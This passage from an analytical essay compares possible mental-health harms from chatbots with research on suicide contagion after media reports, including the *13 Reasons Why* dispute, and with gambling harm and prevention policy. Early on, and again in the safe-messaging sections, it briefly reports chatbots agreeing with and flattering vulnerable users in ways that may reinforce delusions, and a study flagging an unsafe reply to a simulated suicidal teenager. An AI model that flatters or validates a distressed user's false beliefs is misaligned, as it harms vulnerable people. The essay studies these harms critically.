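If the man needed both his tendency to jump to conclusions and the chatbot's agreement to become delusional, then both are component causes in Rothman's sense. That would settle one part of the dispute, because no one could then use the individual-vulnerability account to deny that chatbots cause harm, or the population-level account to deny that susceptibility matters.

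It does not establish who is harmed. Dohnány and colleagues expect the greatest risk among people most vulnerable to mental health difficulties and subtler effects in everyone else, but that description fits both invented scenarios. If *r* is similar for most people, the added cases could be spread across the user base, as in scenario A. If *r* is close to 1 for a few people and low for the rest, the harm will look like scenario B. The two accounts can therefore both accept the loop and still differ on how *r* varies between people.

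The loop also allows for different interventions but gives no basis for ranking them. A developer can lower *a* for everyone by making the model less agreeable. Clinicians and families can try to lower *r* for particular people, for instance by helping them sleep and see friends. A less agreeable model might also comfort people less, which the loop doesn't account for. The loop also doesn't show who is responsible, since it would look the same whether a company knew about it or could not have foreseen it.

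A more serious weakness is that the account can explain almost any case. It can point to the user's side of the loop if the patient was already ill, and to the chatbot's side if the patient was well. Olisaeloka and colleagues, who propose a similar account, think it equally plausible that existing vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively, which then worsens their condition. That may well be true, but it means that evidence the illness came first would not count against the theory.

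The account makes one testable prediction. If agreement drives the loop, making a chatbot less agreeable should weaken false beliefs, most of all among vulnerable users. Ms. A's second episode, with the less compliant GPT-5, is weak evidence against this. A proper test would randomly give some users a less sycophantic model and follow both vulnerable and ordinary people for several months. Nobody would have to receive a more flattering chatbot than the one already on sale, which removes the main ethical objection. OpenAI already compares versions of its models on randomly chosen users before a release, so it would mostly need to measure different outcomes over a longer period.

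## Suicide contagion and the dispute over "13 Reasons Why"

For fifty years, researchers have studied whether newspapers and television can cause suicides. They cannot randomly assign people to see a story, so they compare the number of suicides in a whole population before and after it appears. This comparison can show that the rate changed without identifying who was affected by the story.

The idea that suicide spreads by example is much older than *13 Reasons Why*. In 1774 Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, a novel whose hero kills himself. Rumours of imitators spread through Europe, and authorities in Italy, Leipzig and Copenhagen banned the book. More than a century later, the sociologist Émile Durkheim thought that suggestion could affect only a few people close to the person who had died, and that they would soon have killed themselves anyway. The second claim is an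 early version of the individual-vulnerability account.

### Front-page suicides from 1947 to 1967

Phillips (1974), in *The influence of suggestion on suicide*, tested Durkheim's view using suicides reported on the front page of the New York Times. For each one, he compared the number of US suicides that month with the average for the same month in the years before and after. If the story appeared late in a month, he used the following month instead. For example, Daniel Burros, a Ku Klux Klan leader, died at the start of November 1965, a month with 1,710 suicides. The average for November 1964 (1,639) and November 1966 (1,665) was 1,652, so the excess was 58. Using the same month each year removes seasonal differences, and averaging the years on either side removes a steady trend.

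Suicides exceeded the expected number after 26 of the 33 stories, which would happen about once in 1,500 times if the stories had no effect. Suicides did not rise in the month before a story. The rise after a story was larger when the New York Daily News also kept it on its front page for several days. In Britain, suicides rose by about 14% after the two stories that made the front page of the Daily Mirror, but averaged slightly below the expected number after American stories that did not.

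Phillips also looked for the dip that Durkheim's argument predicts. If a story only hastened deaths that were about to happen, later months should have had fewer suicides than usual. He found no such dip, but he acknowledged that some of the deaths might otherwise have happened years later, which monthly figures could not show.

This kind of comparison depends on accurate dates. Phillips later reported that suicides in television soap operas also led to real ones, but Kessler (1984) found that Phillips had relied on newspaper summaries and misdated eight of the 13 stories. A corrected analysis of daily deaths showed no effect. The evidence for television news held up better. According to *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986), 1,666 American teenagers died by suicide in the week or so after 38 nationally televised stories, about 7% more than the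 1,555 expected.

### A 13% rise after celebrity suicides

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, BMJ, 2020) combined 14 studies of suicides after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. Suicides rose by 13% on average (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%) in the period after the reports, typically four weeks. When the reports included the celebrity's method of suicide, suicides by the same method rose by 30%. The 30% rise is hard to explain unless some of the people who died had come across the coverage.

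The 13% may be somewhat too high. Studies that found little or no effect seem to be missing from the literature, perhaps because nobody published them. Three of the 14 studies concerned the actor Robin Williams, and leaving out two of them lowers the estimate to 10%. The effect was 17% in studies of entertainers and 8% in studies of other celebrities. *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides* (Ha and Yang, 2021) found a 16.4% rise in South Korea within a day of such reports, with women and younger people more affected.

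Each additional article on suicide in general was associated with a 0.2% change, which is well within chance variation. The studies behind that figure combined all kinds of articles, so the effects of harmful and helpful ones may have cancelled out.

### How an interrupted time series works

Most of the studies in the BMJ review used a method called an interrupted time series. Researchers take monthly counts from several years before an event and fit a model to them. The model gives the number of deaths to expect if the event had changed nothing, and the researchers compare this with the actual number. A common version is

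log(expected rate) = level + trend × month + season + step

where the step is zero before the event. If the step afterwards is 0.25, the rate has risen to about 1.28 times what the earlier pattern predicts.

The method assumes that the old pattern would have continued and that nothing else changed at the same time. Researchers can partly check this with a control outcome, such as homicides, that the event should not affect.

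These studies don't require data on who saw the story, which helps because death records don't include what people read. But without that data, the result can't show who was susceptible. A 13% rise could mean that everyone's risk rose by 13%, as in a version of scenario A, or that a small group's risk rose by much more, as in scenario B.

### The rise in April 2017

On March 31, 2017, Netflix released all 13 episodes of *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a 17-year-old girl who dies by suicide and leaves recordings for the people she blames. Suicide prevention organisations immediately objected that the series showed her death graphically and implied that seeking help was futile. The show suited an interrupted time series analysis unusually well, because it had a single release date, everyone saw the same episodes, and teenagers were the main audience. Most of the attention also came quickly,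 as 84% of the Twitter users who mentioned the show between April and June first did so in April.

Two teams analysed US death records. In *Association Between the Release of Netflix’s 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020) studied people aged 10 to 17 and estimated the change in April. In *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States*, Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues studied people aged 10 to 19 from April to June. The table gives their estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

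| | Ages 10–17, April | Ages 10–19, April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Both sexes | +29% (+9% to +53%) | +13% (+6% to +21%) |
| Boys | +35% (+12% to +64%) | +12% (+3% to +22%) |
| Girls | +15% (−11% to +50%) | +22% (+7% to +36%) |

Neither team found a significant rise among older people, and Bridge and colleagues found no change in homicides. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues estimated 94 extra suicides over the three months. Their separate models for each sex gave 66 among boys and 37 among girls, a slightly higher total. Bridge and colleagues estimated 195 extra suicides from April to December.

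Both teams had expected girls to be more affected, since the main character is a girl. The results for ages 10 to 19 fit that expectation in percentage terms, but those for ages 10 to 17 do not. Before the series, though, only about 36 girls aged 10 to 17 died by suicide in an average month, so the estimate for them is too imprecise to rule out either no effect or a 50% increase. Neither team could tell whether any of the young people who died had watched the series.

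### Romer's reanalysis and the expected trend

Daniel Romer, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts that suicide can be contagious. The Wilson Quarterly's *Coverage that Kills* describes a study of six US cities in which he and two colleagues found that news reports led to further suicides. But in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (2020), he disputed the Netflix result. Suicide among American teenagers had been increasing since 2008, and the rate among young men aged 15 to 19 rose by 20% between 2016 and 2017. Romer thought a single television series was unlikely to have caused such a large increase.

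Romer fitted a curved trend to the data on ages 10 to 17 and removed it. Boys' suicides were still unusually high in April, but they had been just as high in March, before the series came out. He found no significant increase for boys over the three months after the release. Girls' suicides rose slightly in April alone, which could have been chance.

Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, replied that they had already allowed for the trend and the season, and that Romer had ignored the season. They pointed out that his figures also showed the April rise in boys. As for March, they noted that Netflix had been showing trailers to young people throughout the month. Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”*, answered that a trailer was unlikely to be as dangerous as the series itself, and that Twitter discussion and internet searches gave no sign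 of concern about contagion until April. He also argued that their forecast assumed a straight-line trend, so it would be too low if the real trend was curving upwards.

The size of the effect depends heavily on that forecast. From April to December 2017, 1,346 people aged 10 to 17 died by suicide, an average of 149.6 a month. An excess of 195 implies that Bridge and colleagues expected about 128 a month. The other rows in this table show what the excess would be if the correct forecast was higher.

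| Expected suicides a month without the series | Extra suicides, April to December |
|---|---|
| 128 | 195 |
| 135 | 131 |
| 142 | 68 |
| 150 | −4 |

The excess of 195 deaths would disappear if the expected number were 17% higher. The published confidence interval, 168 to 222, does not reflect this sensitivity. It appears to have been calculated as if the 195 were a simple count of deaths. Even if the forecast were exactly right, ordinary chance variation in the total of 1,346 would give a range of about 123 to 267.

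Romer's trend has the opposite weakness, because he fitted it to all 60 months of data, including the nine after the release. If the series had a lasting effect, the fitted trend would absorb some of it. The forecast avoids this problem by using only the earlier months, but it misses any acceleration that began around the time of the release. National monthly totals can't separate a lasting effect from a trend that was getting steeper anyway. The homicide comparison doesn't help much, because a worsening trend in teenage suicide need not affect homicides.

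The number of suicides among American boys was clearly unusually high in April 2017. It is much less certain that *13 Reasons Why* caused the increase, and the high March figure is a good reason for doubt. The estimate of 195 is the least reliable number in the dispute because it depends on nine months of forecasting. The finding for ages 10 to 19 covers a shorter period and includes a rise among girls, but it weakened when the researchers transformed the data to make them less skewed. The April increases for each sex alone were then no longer quite significant, although the three-month increases remained significant. Romer suggests using weekly figures, which could show whether the March rise had faded before teenagers started watching.

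### Viewers whom the series may have helped

A change in the total can also hide opposing effects. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues list several surveys of viewers. One covered people who had liked the series on Facebook. Among those who already had suicidal thoughts, 16.5% said the thoughts increased after watching, while 59.2% said they decreased. Another involved 87 suicidal young people in an emergency department, and about half of those who had seen the series thought it had raised their risk. Fans and emergency patients are very different samples, and both surveys relied on people's own judgements of how the series had affected them.

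News stories about people who had suicidal thoughts and found a way to cope may prevent some suicides. Researchers call this protective effect the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who is about to kill himself until three boys remind him of another way out. On April 28, 2017, the rapper Logic released a song named after the phone number of the US suicide prevention lifeline. The lifeline then received the second-highest call volume in its history. More calls do not necessarily mean fewer deaths, but the song came out while teenagers were watching *13 Reasons Why*, so it could have offset some of the harm.

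In a survey about the second season, Romer and colleagues found that vulnerable viewers who finished it were less suicidal afterwards than those who had not watched, while those who stopped partway seemed to be worse off. People may stop watching because they already feel worse, so the comparison does not show that finishing the season protects anyone. The survey does illustrate how the series' effects can differ between viewers, which would make it look safer in national totals than it was for the viewers it harmed.

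### Guidelines for editors

Under guidelines for reporting suicide, journalists should avoid glorifying it, describing how the person died or repeatedly returning to the same case, and should say where to find help. The best-known example of their use comes from Vienna. *The Werther Effect Is Real* reports that suicides in the city's subway rose from one in 1983 to 11 in 1987 and fell only after the Austrian media toned down their coverage. *The Werther Effect* credits the finding to Etzersdorfer and Sonneck.

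The Vienna case is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and an unusually bad year is often followed by a better one. Some people might also have died elsewhere instead, so a fall in subway suicides does not establish a fall in the city's total. The BMJ meta-analysis calls guidelines the best available population-level intervention, but it did not test them, because none of its studies rated whether news reports followed the recommendations. Its support for guidelines rests indirectly on the evidence that prominent coverage does harm. In several countries with guidelines, journalists have objected that this evidence is too weak to justify changing how they work.

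A supporter of the individual-vulnerability account could reply that news reports are dangerous mainly to people who are already suicidal. The studies of individuals that Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite support this, as they found worse effects on mood and suicidal thoughts among people who had previously considered suicide. But about 9.4 million American adults, or 4%, had seriously considered suicide in the year covered by a survey the researchers cite. If this group accounted for half of all suicides and celebrity reports affected nobody else, a 26% rise in the group's risk would still raise total suicides by 13%.

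Guidelines would prevent those deaths just as well as they would prevent deaths spread across the whole readership. An editor can't identify suicidal readers or print a separate edition for them, but can leave a harmful detail out of every copy. The other 96% of readers lose very little. This population strategy works even if the individual-vulnerability account is right about who is harmed. Rose's worry that a small risk may outweigh the small benefit to each person largely doesn't apply, because leaving out a detail is unlikely to hurt anyone.

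The argument is weaker for a measure that does deprive people of something. Netflix removed the scene of the main character's death in 2019, according to *The Historical Significance of Titicut Follies in Psychiatric Treatment*. Viewers could still follow the story without that scene, but removing the whole series would also have taken it away from viewers who said it had helped them.

### Safe-messaging rules for chatbots

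A chatbot developer is in some ways better placed than a newspaper editor, who has to persuade many journalists to follow the paper's guidelines. The developer can change how one model replies to hundreds of millions of people. But the chatbot writes a new reply each time, so the developer can't read it in advance.

Recent research has begun to apply similar ideas to chatbots. *CR4T* (2026), which proposes a system that rewrites chatbot replies to adolescents, draws on the Papageno research. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) studies a situation that newspapers never face, in which a suicidal person has refused the suggestion to seek help but keeps talking. The researchers record whether the chatbot then encourages the person to make their surroundings safer or go where there are other people, and whether it claims to have feelings or promises to stay.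 A promise to stay might comfort someone briefly but might also make them less likely to call a friend.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested several chatbots with the same opening message from a simulated suicidal teenage girl and flagged unsafe features of each reply. Claude Sonnet 5 recognised the risk in its first reply and asked her directly whether she was thinking of ending her life. The study flagged a problem in Grok 4.3's twentieth reply, which a check of opening replies alone would have missed.

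These studies resemble checks of whether newspaper articles follow the guidelines. Research on chatbots doesn't yet have an equivalent of Phillips's work, which linked newspaper coverage to the number of deaths. Rules on how chatbots should respond in a crisis therefore rest partly on an analogy with the press.

Chatbots are only partly analogous to suicide reports. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest that these reports may do harm because readers identify with the person who died, come to see suicide as a normal response to trouble through repeated coverage, or learn how someone died. A chatbot could make suicide seem normal by agreeing with a desperate user, and it could give out dangerous information. But in most conversations there is no dead celebrity to identify with. A chatbot can also reply to the user, which gives it chances to help that a newspaper article lacks.

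### Dates and comparison groups for chatbots

An interrupted time series works best when many people are exposed to the same thing on a known date. People took up chatbots gradually, use them in private and have different conversations with them, so most chatbot use has no clear "before" and "after" to compare. National death statistics could also reveal only a large effect. In addition, a prominent news report of a suicide after chatbot use could itself lead to further deaths among people who have never used a chatbot.

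Changes to the models do have dates, so researchers could check whether emergency visits for self-harm or calls to crisis lines, which are much more common than suicides, changed afterward. The flattering update to GPT-4o was too brief for most such studies, but OpenAI's safety update of October 2025 and its retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026 were lasting changes. Any effect of the retirement would be hard to detect in national figures because so few people still used the model. OpenAI itself could compare those users' conversations before and after the retirement.

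Age limits allow another comparison. If OpenAI's teen mode protects teenagers, emergency visits should fall among 17-year-olds compared with 18-year-olds, who are similar in most other ways. Teenagers who pose as adults would make the effect look smaller than it is.

In the 1960s a researcher named Motto looked for a fall in suicides during newspaper strikes in seven American cities and did not find one. Researchers could study chatbot outages in the same way, but outages usually last hours, so they could reveal only immediate effects, such as a change in calls to crisis lines that night. Researchers would also be measuring what happens when people suddenly lose a chatbot they rely on, which may differ from never having had it.

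Staggered releases would be more useful than any of these, because they provide a comparison group. Suppose a company releases a less sycophantic model in one region in March and in a similar region in June. Both regions had 1,000 emergency visits for self-harm a week in February. By May the first region has 1,045 and the second has 1,100. Researchers who looked only at the first region before and after the release would find a 4.5% rise and might blame the new model. But visits rose by 10% where people still had the old model, so the new one may have prevented about 5% of the visits the first region would otherwise have had.

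The second region replaces the forecast that Romer and Bridge disagreed about. Its visits show how the trend actually developed, including any curvature, as long as the two regions would otherwise have changed in the same way. A company could make that assumption more likely to hold by dividing its market into many regions and choosing their release dates at random. It would need to publish the dates and keep the old model running in each region until its release date. If early results showed that the new model was clearly safer, the company would also have to decide whether to end the comparison early.

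## Gambling: from "responsible gambling" to the Lancet commission

Gambling companies, like chatbot companies, sell a legal product that most customers use without obvious harm. Some gamblers lose their savings or their marriages, and a few die by suicide. Researchers know far more about harmed gamblers than about harmed chatbot users, and governments have tried both helping individual gamblers and changing the games. Unlike a newspaper editor, an online gambling company can see what each customer does, so it could follow either strategy.

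### The Reno model

The Reno model, the best-known statement of the individual approach to gambling, comes from *A science-based framework for responsible gambling* (2004), by the psychologists Alex Blaszczynski, Robert Ladouceur and Howard Shaffer. They assume that gambling gives people pleasure and communities some economic benefit, that most people can gamble safely, and that a minority come to serious harm by gambling too much. They argue that individuals should decide whether to gamble, but need accurate information to do so, such as the odds of winning. Companies should therefore inform all customers, and people who have developed a gambling problem or are likely to should get special help.

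In practice, "responsible gambling" has meant signs about the odds, codes of conduct for venues, counselling, and self-exclusion, in which gamblers ask a venue or website to turn them away. Most of the experts Cooper and colleagues interviewed about wellness chatbots held a similar view of what companies owe adult users.

The Reno model was designed to reduce both the incidence and the prevalence of gambling harm, and it gives governments final responsibility for consumer protection laws. Its defenders call it one tactic within public health rather than a rival to it. *Extending the RENO Model* (Shaffer, Ladouceur and colleagues, 2016) applies its principles to the treatment of patients. *Critiquing the Reno Model I-IV International Influence on Regulators and Governments (2004–2015)* (Hancock and Smith, 2017) argues that the model shaped policy in many countries for over a decade by stressing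 individuals' responsibility for harm, and that it gave governments an excuse for weak regulation.

Informed choice also does little for people who have trouble stopping. Someone gambling their rent money on a slot machine may already know the odds. A sign showing the odds doesn't change the machine's speed of play or maximum bet per spin, which the manufacturer sets.

### The Lancet commission

Wardle, Degenhardt and colleagues (2024), in *The Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling*, treat gambling as a public health threat that requires much tighter regulation of the industry. They pooled surveys from around the world and estimated that 46.2% of adults and 17.9% of adolescents had gambled in the past year. About 449 million adults had at least occasionally experienced one symptom or bad consequence of gambling, and an estimated 80 million of them had gambling disorder or problematic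 gambling. A policy aimed at problem gamblers would leave out the other 369 million, although the threshold for counting them, a single occasional symptom, is low.

The commission's case against particular products rests partly on differences in their rates of gambling disorder. The disorder could affect 15.8% of adults who use online casino or slot games, compared with 8.9% of those who bet on sports. Among adolescents, the figures are 26.4% and 16.3%. The difference could arise because online slots are fast and always available, or because people who already have a gambling problem seek out the fastest games. Izquierdo-Condoy, Vasconez-Gonzalez and Ortiz-Prado (2026), in *Online gambling as a public health and regulatory challenge*, share the commission's outlook but acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from surveys at a single point in time. They also cite newer research in which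 adolescents with depressive symptoms seemed more likely to gamble online later.

The commission also blames marketing, because companies use customer data to tailor offers and prolong play. The Association of Directors of Public Health's *Policy Position* (2026) cites figures showing that 35% of British problem gamblers receive daily incentives to gamble, compared with 4% of people not harmed by gambling. Problem gamblers have more accounts and use them more, so some of this gap would exist even if companies treated all customers alike. Still, companies that base offers on a customer's betting could use the same data to identify customers with a gambling problem.

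Wardle and colleagues recommend less advertising and availability, compulsory identity checks to keep children out, enforceable limits on deposits and bets, and regulators who are independent of the industry. They want "universal precommitment", under which gamblers choose a limit in advance and every operator must enforce it. They also want governments to replace industry money for research and treatment. They call help for individuals essential but think that governments have neglected population measures. Among 80 jurisdictions that passed new gambling laws between 2018 and 2023, only a third gave a health-related reason, and those reasons often concerned only addiction.

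### Half the harm among low-risk gamblers

The commission says that a substantial proportion of harm falls on people who do not have a gambling disorder. The best-known numbers come from the Australian study *Assessing gambling-related harm in Victoria* (Browne, Langham and colleagues, 2016). It sorted gamblers by their scores on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which asks nine questions, such as whether the person has bet more than they could afford to lose. A score of 1 or 2 makes someone a low-risk gambler, 3 to 7 a moderate-risk gambler, and 8 or more a problem gambler.

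First, 4,136 people affected by gambling went through a checklist of more than 70 harms, from reduced savings to bankruptcy. The researchers turned these answers into short descriptions of a person's situation. Then 735 professionals and members of the public judged how much each situation would reduce someone's quality of life, partly by saying how much lifespan they would give up to avoid it. Finally, the researchers multiplied the average loss in quality of life in each group by the number of Victorians in it.

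| | Average loss per person, as a share of a year in full health | Share of total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk gamblers | 0.13 | 50% |
| Moderate-risk gamblers | 0.29 | 34% |
| Problem gamblers | 0.44 | 15% |

By this estimate, nearly 85% of the harm falls on people below the threshold for problem gambling, which is the prevention paradox from scenario A. A problem gambler loses more than three times as much as a low-risk gambler, but the figures imply about 11 low-risk gamblers for every problem gambler.

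Delfabbro and King (2017), in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling*, had several objections to research of this kind. They thought it put some gamblers in the wrong risk group and confused behaviour with harm. Its yes-or-no questions understated how often problem gamblers suffer each harm, and its definitions of harm were so broad that they included trivial things. Delfabbro, King and Georgiou (2020), in *Opportunity Cost and Gambling*, developed the last point by sorting the checklist into three groups:

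- **Substitution.** The person spends money or time on gambling instead of something else. In the Victorian data, 21% of low-risk gamblers reported reduced savings and 7.6% spent less time with people they cared about.
- **Bad priorities.** Gambling displaces something important. About 1.9% paid bills late, and 0.6% did not fully attend to their children's needs.
- **Direct damage.** Some other part of life gets worse. About 3.2% reported more conflict in a relationship, and 3.2% did worse at work or in their studies.

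Six of the ten harms that low-risk gamblers reported most often were substitutions. Spending $30 a week on betting leaves a person with less money for other things, as would spending it on football tickets. Delfabbro and colleagues would still count reduced savings as a harm, but only when the person calls it at least a moderate problem and gambling clearly caused it.

Browne and Rockloff (2017), in *The dangers of conflating gambling-related harm with disordered gambling*, replied that the 50% figure came from raters' judgments of each person's situation as a whole, not from a count of harms. The raters could have answered that the situation had no effect on quality of life. This is a good answer to the criticism that the study gave lost savings the same weight as a lost job.

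It leaves the question of whether 0.13 is a believable average. Browne, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement*, cite a later survey of Victoria in which only 29.2% of low-risk gamblers reported any of ten common harms. If the others lost nothing, those 29.2% would have to lose an average of

0.13 ÷ 0.292 ≈ 0.45

of a healthy year each, which is as much as the average problem gambler. The list of ten may miss some harms, but 0.45 is hard to credit for people whose commonest complaint is reduced savings. One possible reason for the high estimate is that Browne's team had recruited some of the 4,136 people precisely because gambling had harmed them at some time in their lives. The low-risk gamblers among them may have been worse off than usual.

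Gamblers' own answers to a standard health questionnaire also suggest a much lower figure. After adjustment for mental illness, drinking, drug use and other differences, low-risk gamblers showed no statistically detectable loss of health, while moderate-risk gamblers lost about half as much health as problem gamblers. The questionnaire covers things like physical pain, which gambling seldom affects, so it may miss some harm.

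The next table keeps the group sizes implied by the Victorian study and the loss of 0.44 per problem gambler, but changes the other two losses.

| Loss per low-risk gambler | Loss per moderate-risk gambler | Low-risk share | Moderate-risk share | Problem gamblers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.29 | 50% | 34% | 15% |
| 0.065 | 0.29 | 34% | 46% | 20% |
| 0 | 0.29 | 0% | 69% | 31% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0% | 44% | 56% |

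Even if low-risk gambling did no harm, problem gamblers would bear less than a third of the total, unless the estimate for moderate-risk gamblers is also much too high. The claim that most harm falls on people below the threshold for problem gambling is therefore much safer than the claim that half of it falls on low-risk gamblers. Delfabbro and King are probably right about the low-risk group, but that alone doesn't show that most of the harm falls on a small group of problem gamblers.

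### Counting harms

Browne and Rockloff (2018), in *Prevalence of gambling-related harm provides evidence for the prevention paradox*, surveyed 1,524 gamblers about 72 harms and counted how many people in each group had suffered each one. For most of the harms, including serious ones such as losing a job, needing emergency welfare and domestic violence, more of the people affected were outside the problem-gambling group than in it. If this is right, the objection that harms outside that group are trivial is much weaker.

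But surveys easily exaggerate rare events in large groups. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 gamblers are problem gamblers, and that four of those 20 have lost a job through gambling and nobody else has. If just 1% of the other 980 report a job loss by mistake, they will add about ten false cases, and lower-risk gamblers will account for about 70% of the reported job losses. OpenAI has the same difficulty in detecting rare signs of psychosis. Nobody knows how many of the Australian answers were mistakes, but a few could be enough to exaggerate the harm among lower-risk gamblers.

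The results also depend on which harms researchers include. Browne and colleagues' 2021 review describes a New South Wales survey of 21 moderate to severe harms, in which problem gamblers experienced about half of the harms. In a Finnish survey, people with less severe problems accounted for most of the financial, emotional and work-related harms, but those with the most severe problems tended to account for harms to health and relationships.

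The University of Massachusetts' *Gambling Harms and the Prevention Paradox in Massachusetts* (2021) shows that the same data can support both population-level and individual-vulnerability accounts of harm. The researchers divided 5,852 regular gamblers into four groups by how far they had lost control of their gambling. The three less severe groups reported 72.9% of all harms. But the most severe group made up more than 70% of the people who reported six or seven harms, and at least 90% of those who reported nine or more. Which figures matter more depends on whether the goal is to reduce the total number of harms or to keep individuals from suffering many of them.

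People also move between these groups. Limited evidence suggests that they move in and out of the low-risk category more than any other, according to the Australian National University's *Harm profiles associated with low risk gambling* (2023). Some people classed as low-risk this year may have been at higher risk before, or may be later.

Research on chatbots has the same problem of definition. Phang and colleagues found that people socialised slightly less after a month with ChatGPT. For a man who would otherwise have watched television with his flatmate, an evening with a chatbot may just be a substitution. If he stops answering his sister's calls, it starts to look like a bad priority, and if he loses his friends, that loss is direct damage. A questionnaire that gives all three the same score could make chatbots look harmful to almost everyone. The survey that classed 76% of regular users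 as having mild to moderate problematic use may have had this fault.

### The i-frame and the s-frame

Even when harm is concentrated in a few people, the best way to prevent it may be a measure that applies to everyone. A lower maximum bet could be the best protection for problem gamblers even if nobody else benefits, just as cautious reporting of suicide protects the few readers who are suicidal. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein discussed the choice between individual and system-wide interventions more generally in a 2022 paper, *The i-frame and the s-frame*.

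An individual-frame or "i-frame" policy helps people choose better within the existing system, while a system-frame or "s-frame" policy changes the system itself through rules, prices or product design. For chatbots, a reminder to take a break is an i-frame policy, and a law that restricts flattery would be an s-frame policy. Chater and Loewenstein had long supported i-frame policies, but concluded that the results were disappointingly modest. They also thought these policies drew attention and support away from larger reforms, and that companies promoted them for that reason. One of their examples is the oil company BP, which popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint.

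Public health researchers study this sort of influence as part of the commercial determinants of health, the ways companies affect people's health through their products, marketing, lobbying and funding of research. *‘Playing to extinction’* (Rintoul, McLaren and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to gambling and suicide. The title is an industry phrase for the point when a customer has run out of money.

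Their clearest example is ClubsNSW, which represents clubs with gaming machines in New South Wales. In 2010, Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, recommended universal precommitment. ClubsNSW campaigned against politicians in marginal seats, and the national government's attempt to pass the reform failed. Before three elections, the group also signed agreements with the state's premiers that supported a voluntary version run by each venue. By 2025, no Australian government had introduced the universal version statewide.

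This is good evidence that the industry preferred i-frame policies and used its money to get them. The evidence about research is less direct. Wardle and colleagues say that the industry has considerable influence over gambling research, and Rintoul and colleagues, whose lead author also served on the Lancet commission, say that the research is biased towards individual causes. Showing that funding caused the bias would call for comparing industry-funded studies with independent studies of the same question. Companies' support for a measure is also not a reason to dismiss it. They may like self-exclusion because it costs them little, and it may still help the people who use it.

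### Self-exclusion and stake limits

Defenders of the individual approach can point out that, on the Lancet commission's figures, roughly four in five adults who gamble have not had even one symptom or bad consequence. A strict limit would restrict these people for the sake of others, and might send some heavy gamblers to illegal websites that have no limits. People with severe problems also need more than a slightly safer machine. Researchers in Massachusetts found that most problem gamblers had relapsed rather than developed a problem for the first time, and concluded that treatment there may matter as much as prevention.

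There is some evidence that self-exclusion helps. In a 2007 study, Ladouceur, who co-wrote the Reno model, and two colleagues followed 161 people who had excluded themselves from casinos in Quebec. Over two years, the participants reported weaker urges to gamble, fewer symptoms of gambling disorder and less disruption to their work and social lives. But the study had no comparison group, and people tend to exclude themselves when things are at their worst, so many would probably have improved somewhat anyway.

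Self-exclusion also reaches only people who recognise that they have a problem and act on it. Rintoul and colleagues report that gamblers in Australia may have to fill in a paper form for each venue and supply a passport photograph so that staff can recognise them at the door. A central online register would be much easier to use, so the Australian system's poor reach is partly due to its design.

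A stake limit applies to everyone who plays. In a 2005 study, Louise Sharpe and colleagues, including Blaszczynski, another Reno model author, observed 779 people playing ordinary and modified gaming machines in Australian clubs and hotels. On machines with a maximum bet of $1 instead of $10, people played for less time, made fewer bets and lost less money. They also drank and smoked less. This is more direct evidence about the product than the Quebec study provides about self-exclusion, because the researchers could compare the two kinds of machine. But the study covers only what people did at those machines, and someone who lost less there could have gambled more elsewhere.

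Evidence from larger changes supports the same conclusion. Losses on gaming machines in Australia fell markedly after governments reduced the maximum bet, though also after they banned smoking in venues and removed cash machines. Norway's government stopped gaming machines from accepting banknotes in 2006. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, reports that young people then gambled less often, whether they had been light, moderate or heavy gamblers. This measure made heavy spending less convenient and was not strictly a stake limit, but it is evidence that changing the product can affect heavy gamblers too.

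In 2025, Britain capped online slot bets at £5 a spin, or £2 for adults under 25. It is too early to know much about the caps' effect on long-term harm.

Neither self-exclusion nor stake limits have been shown to reduce bankruptcies or suicides, so a comparison has to rest on spending, symptoms and reach. If 5% of problem gamblers excluded themselves and this halved the harm they suffered, total harm among problem gamblers would fall by 2.5%. A stake limit that reached all of them and reduced each one's harm by only 3% would do slightly more. Self-exclusion may still be far more valuable for the person who signs up, and a government could easily have both.

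How much a restriction burdens safe gamblers depends on how strict it is. A $1 limit per spin doesn't affect someone who bets 20 cents, but a ban on gaming machines would stop that person from playing them at all. Limits are easiest to defend when they prevent the most dangerous play and leave ordinary play alone.

### Revenue from heavy gamblers and heavy users

A gambling company earns what its customers lose, so the people in the most trouble often bring in the most money. The Productivity Commission estimated in 2010 that problem gamblers accounted for about 40% of spending on Australian gaming machines, with a plausible range of 22% to 60%. The industry's dependence on problem gamblers varies by product. The Victorian Department of Justice and Community Safety's *Losses by gambling product and risk status* (2025) reports that people with at least some risk accounted for 24% of losses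 on lotteries and scratch tickets in 2022–23, a smaller share than for other forms of gambling. Problem gamblers had a disproportionate share of losses on gaming machines, betting and casino table games.

Chatbot companies do not appear to have published anything similar, but under their pricing, revenue appears to depend less on heavy users. A subscriber pays $20 a month whether they send ten messages or several thousand, and heavy users cost the company more to serve. Most ChatGPT users have paid nothing. If 5% of weekly users pay, and these include all of the 0.15% who show signs of emotional attachment, that group would make up 3% of subscribers. By comparison, problem gamblers account for 40% of spending on Australian machines.

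A company that doesn't charge by the message could still profit from dependence, because attached customers stay subscribed longer. Suppose, using invented cancellation rates, that 10% of ordinary subscribers and 2% of attached ones cancel a $20 monthly subscription each month. Ordinary subscribers would stay for ten months on average and pay $200, while attached ones would stay for 50 months and pay $1,000.

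OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o offers a little evidence both for and against the comparison with gambling. The company restored the model for paying subscribers, which suggests that it cared about keeping them. But it later retired the model, and a casino would be unlikely to remove the machine its best customers preferred.

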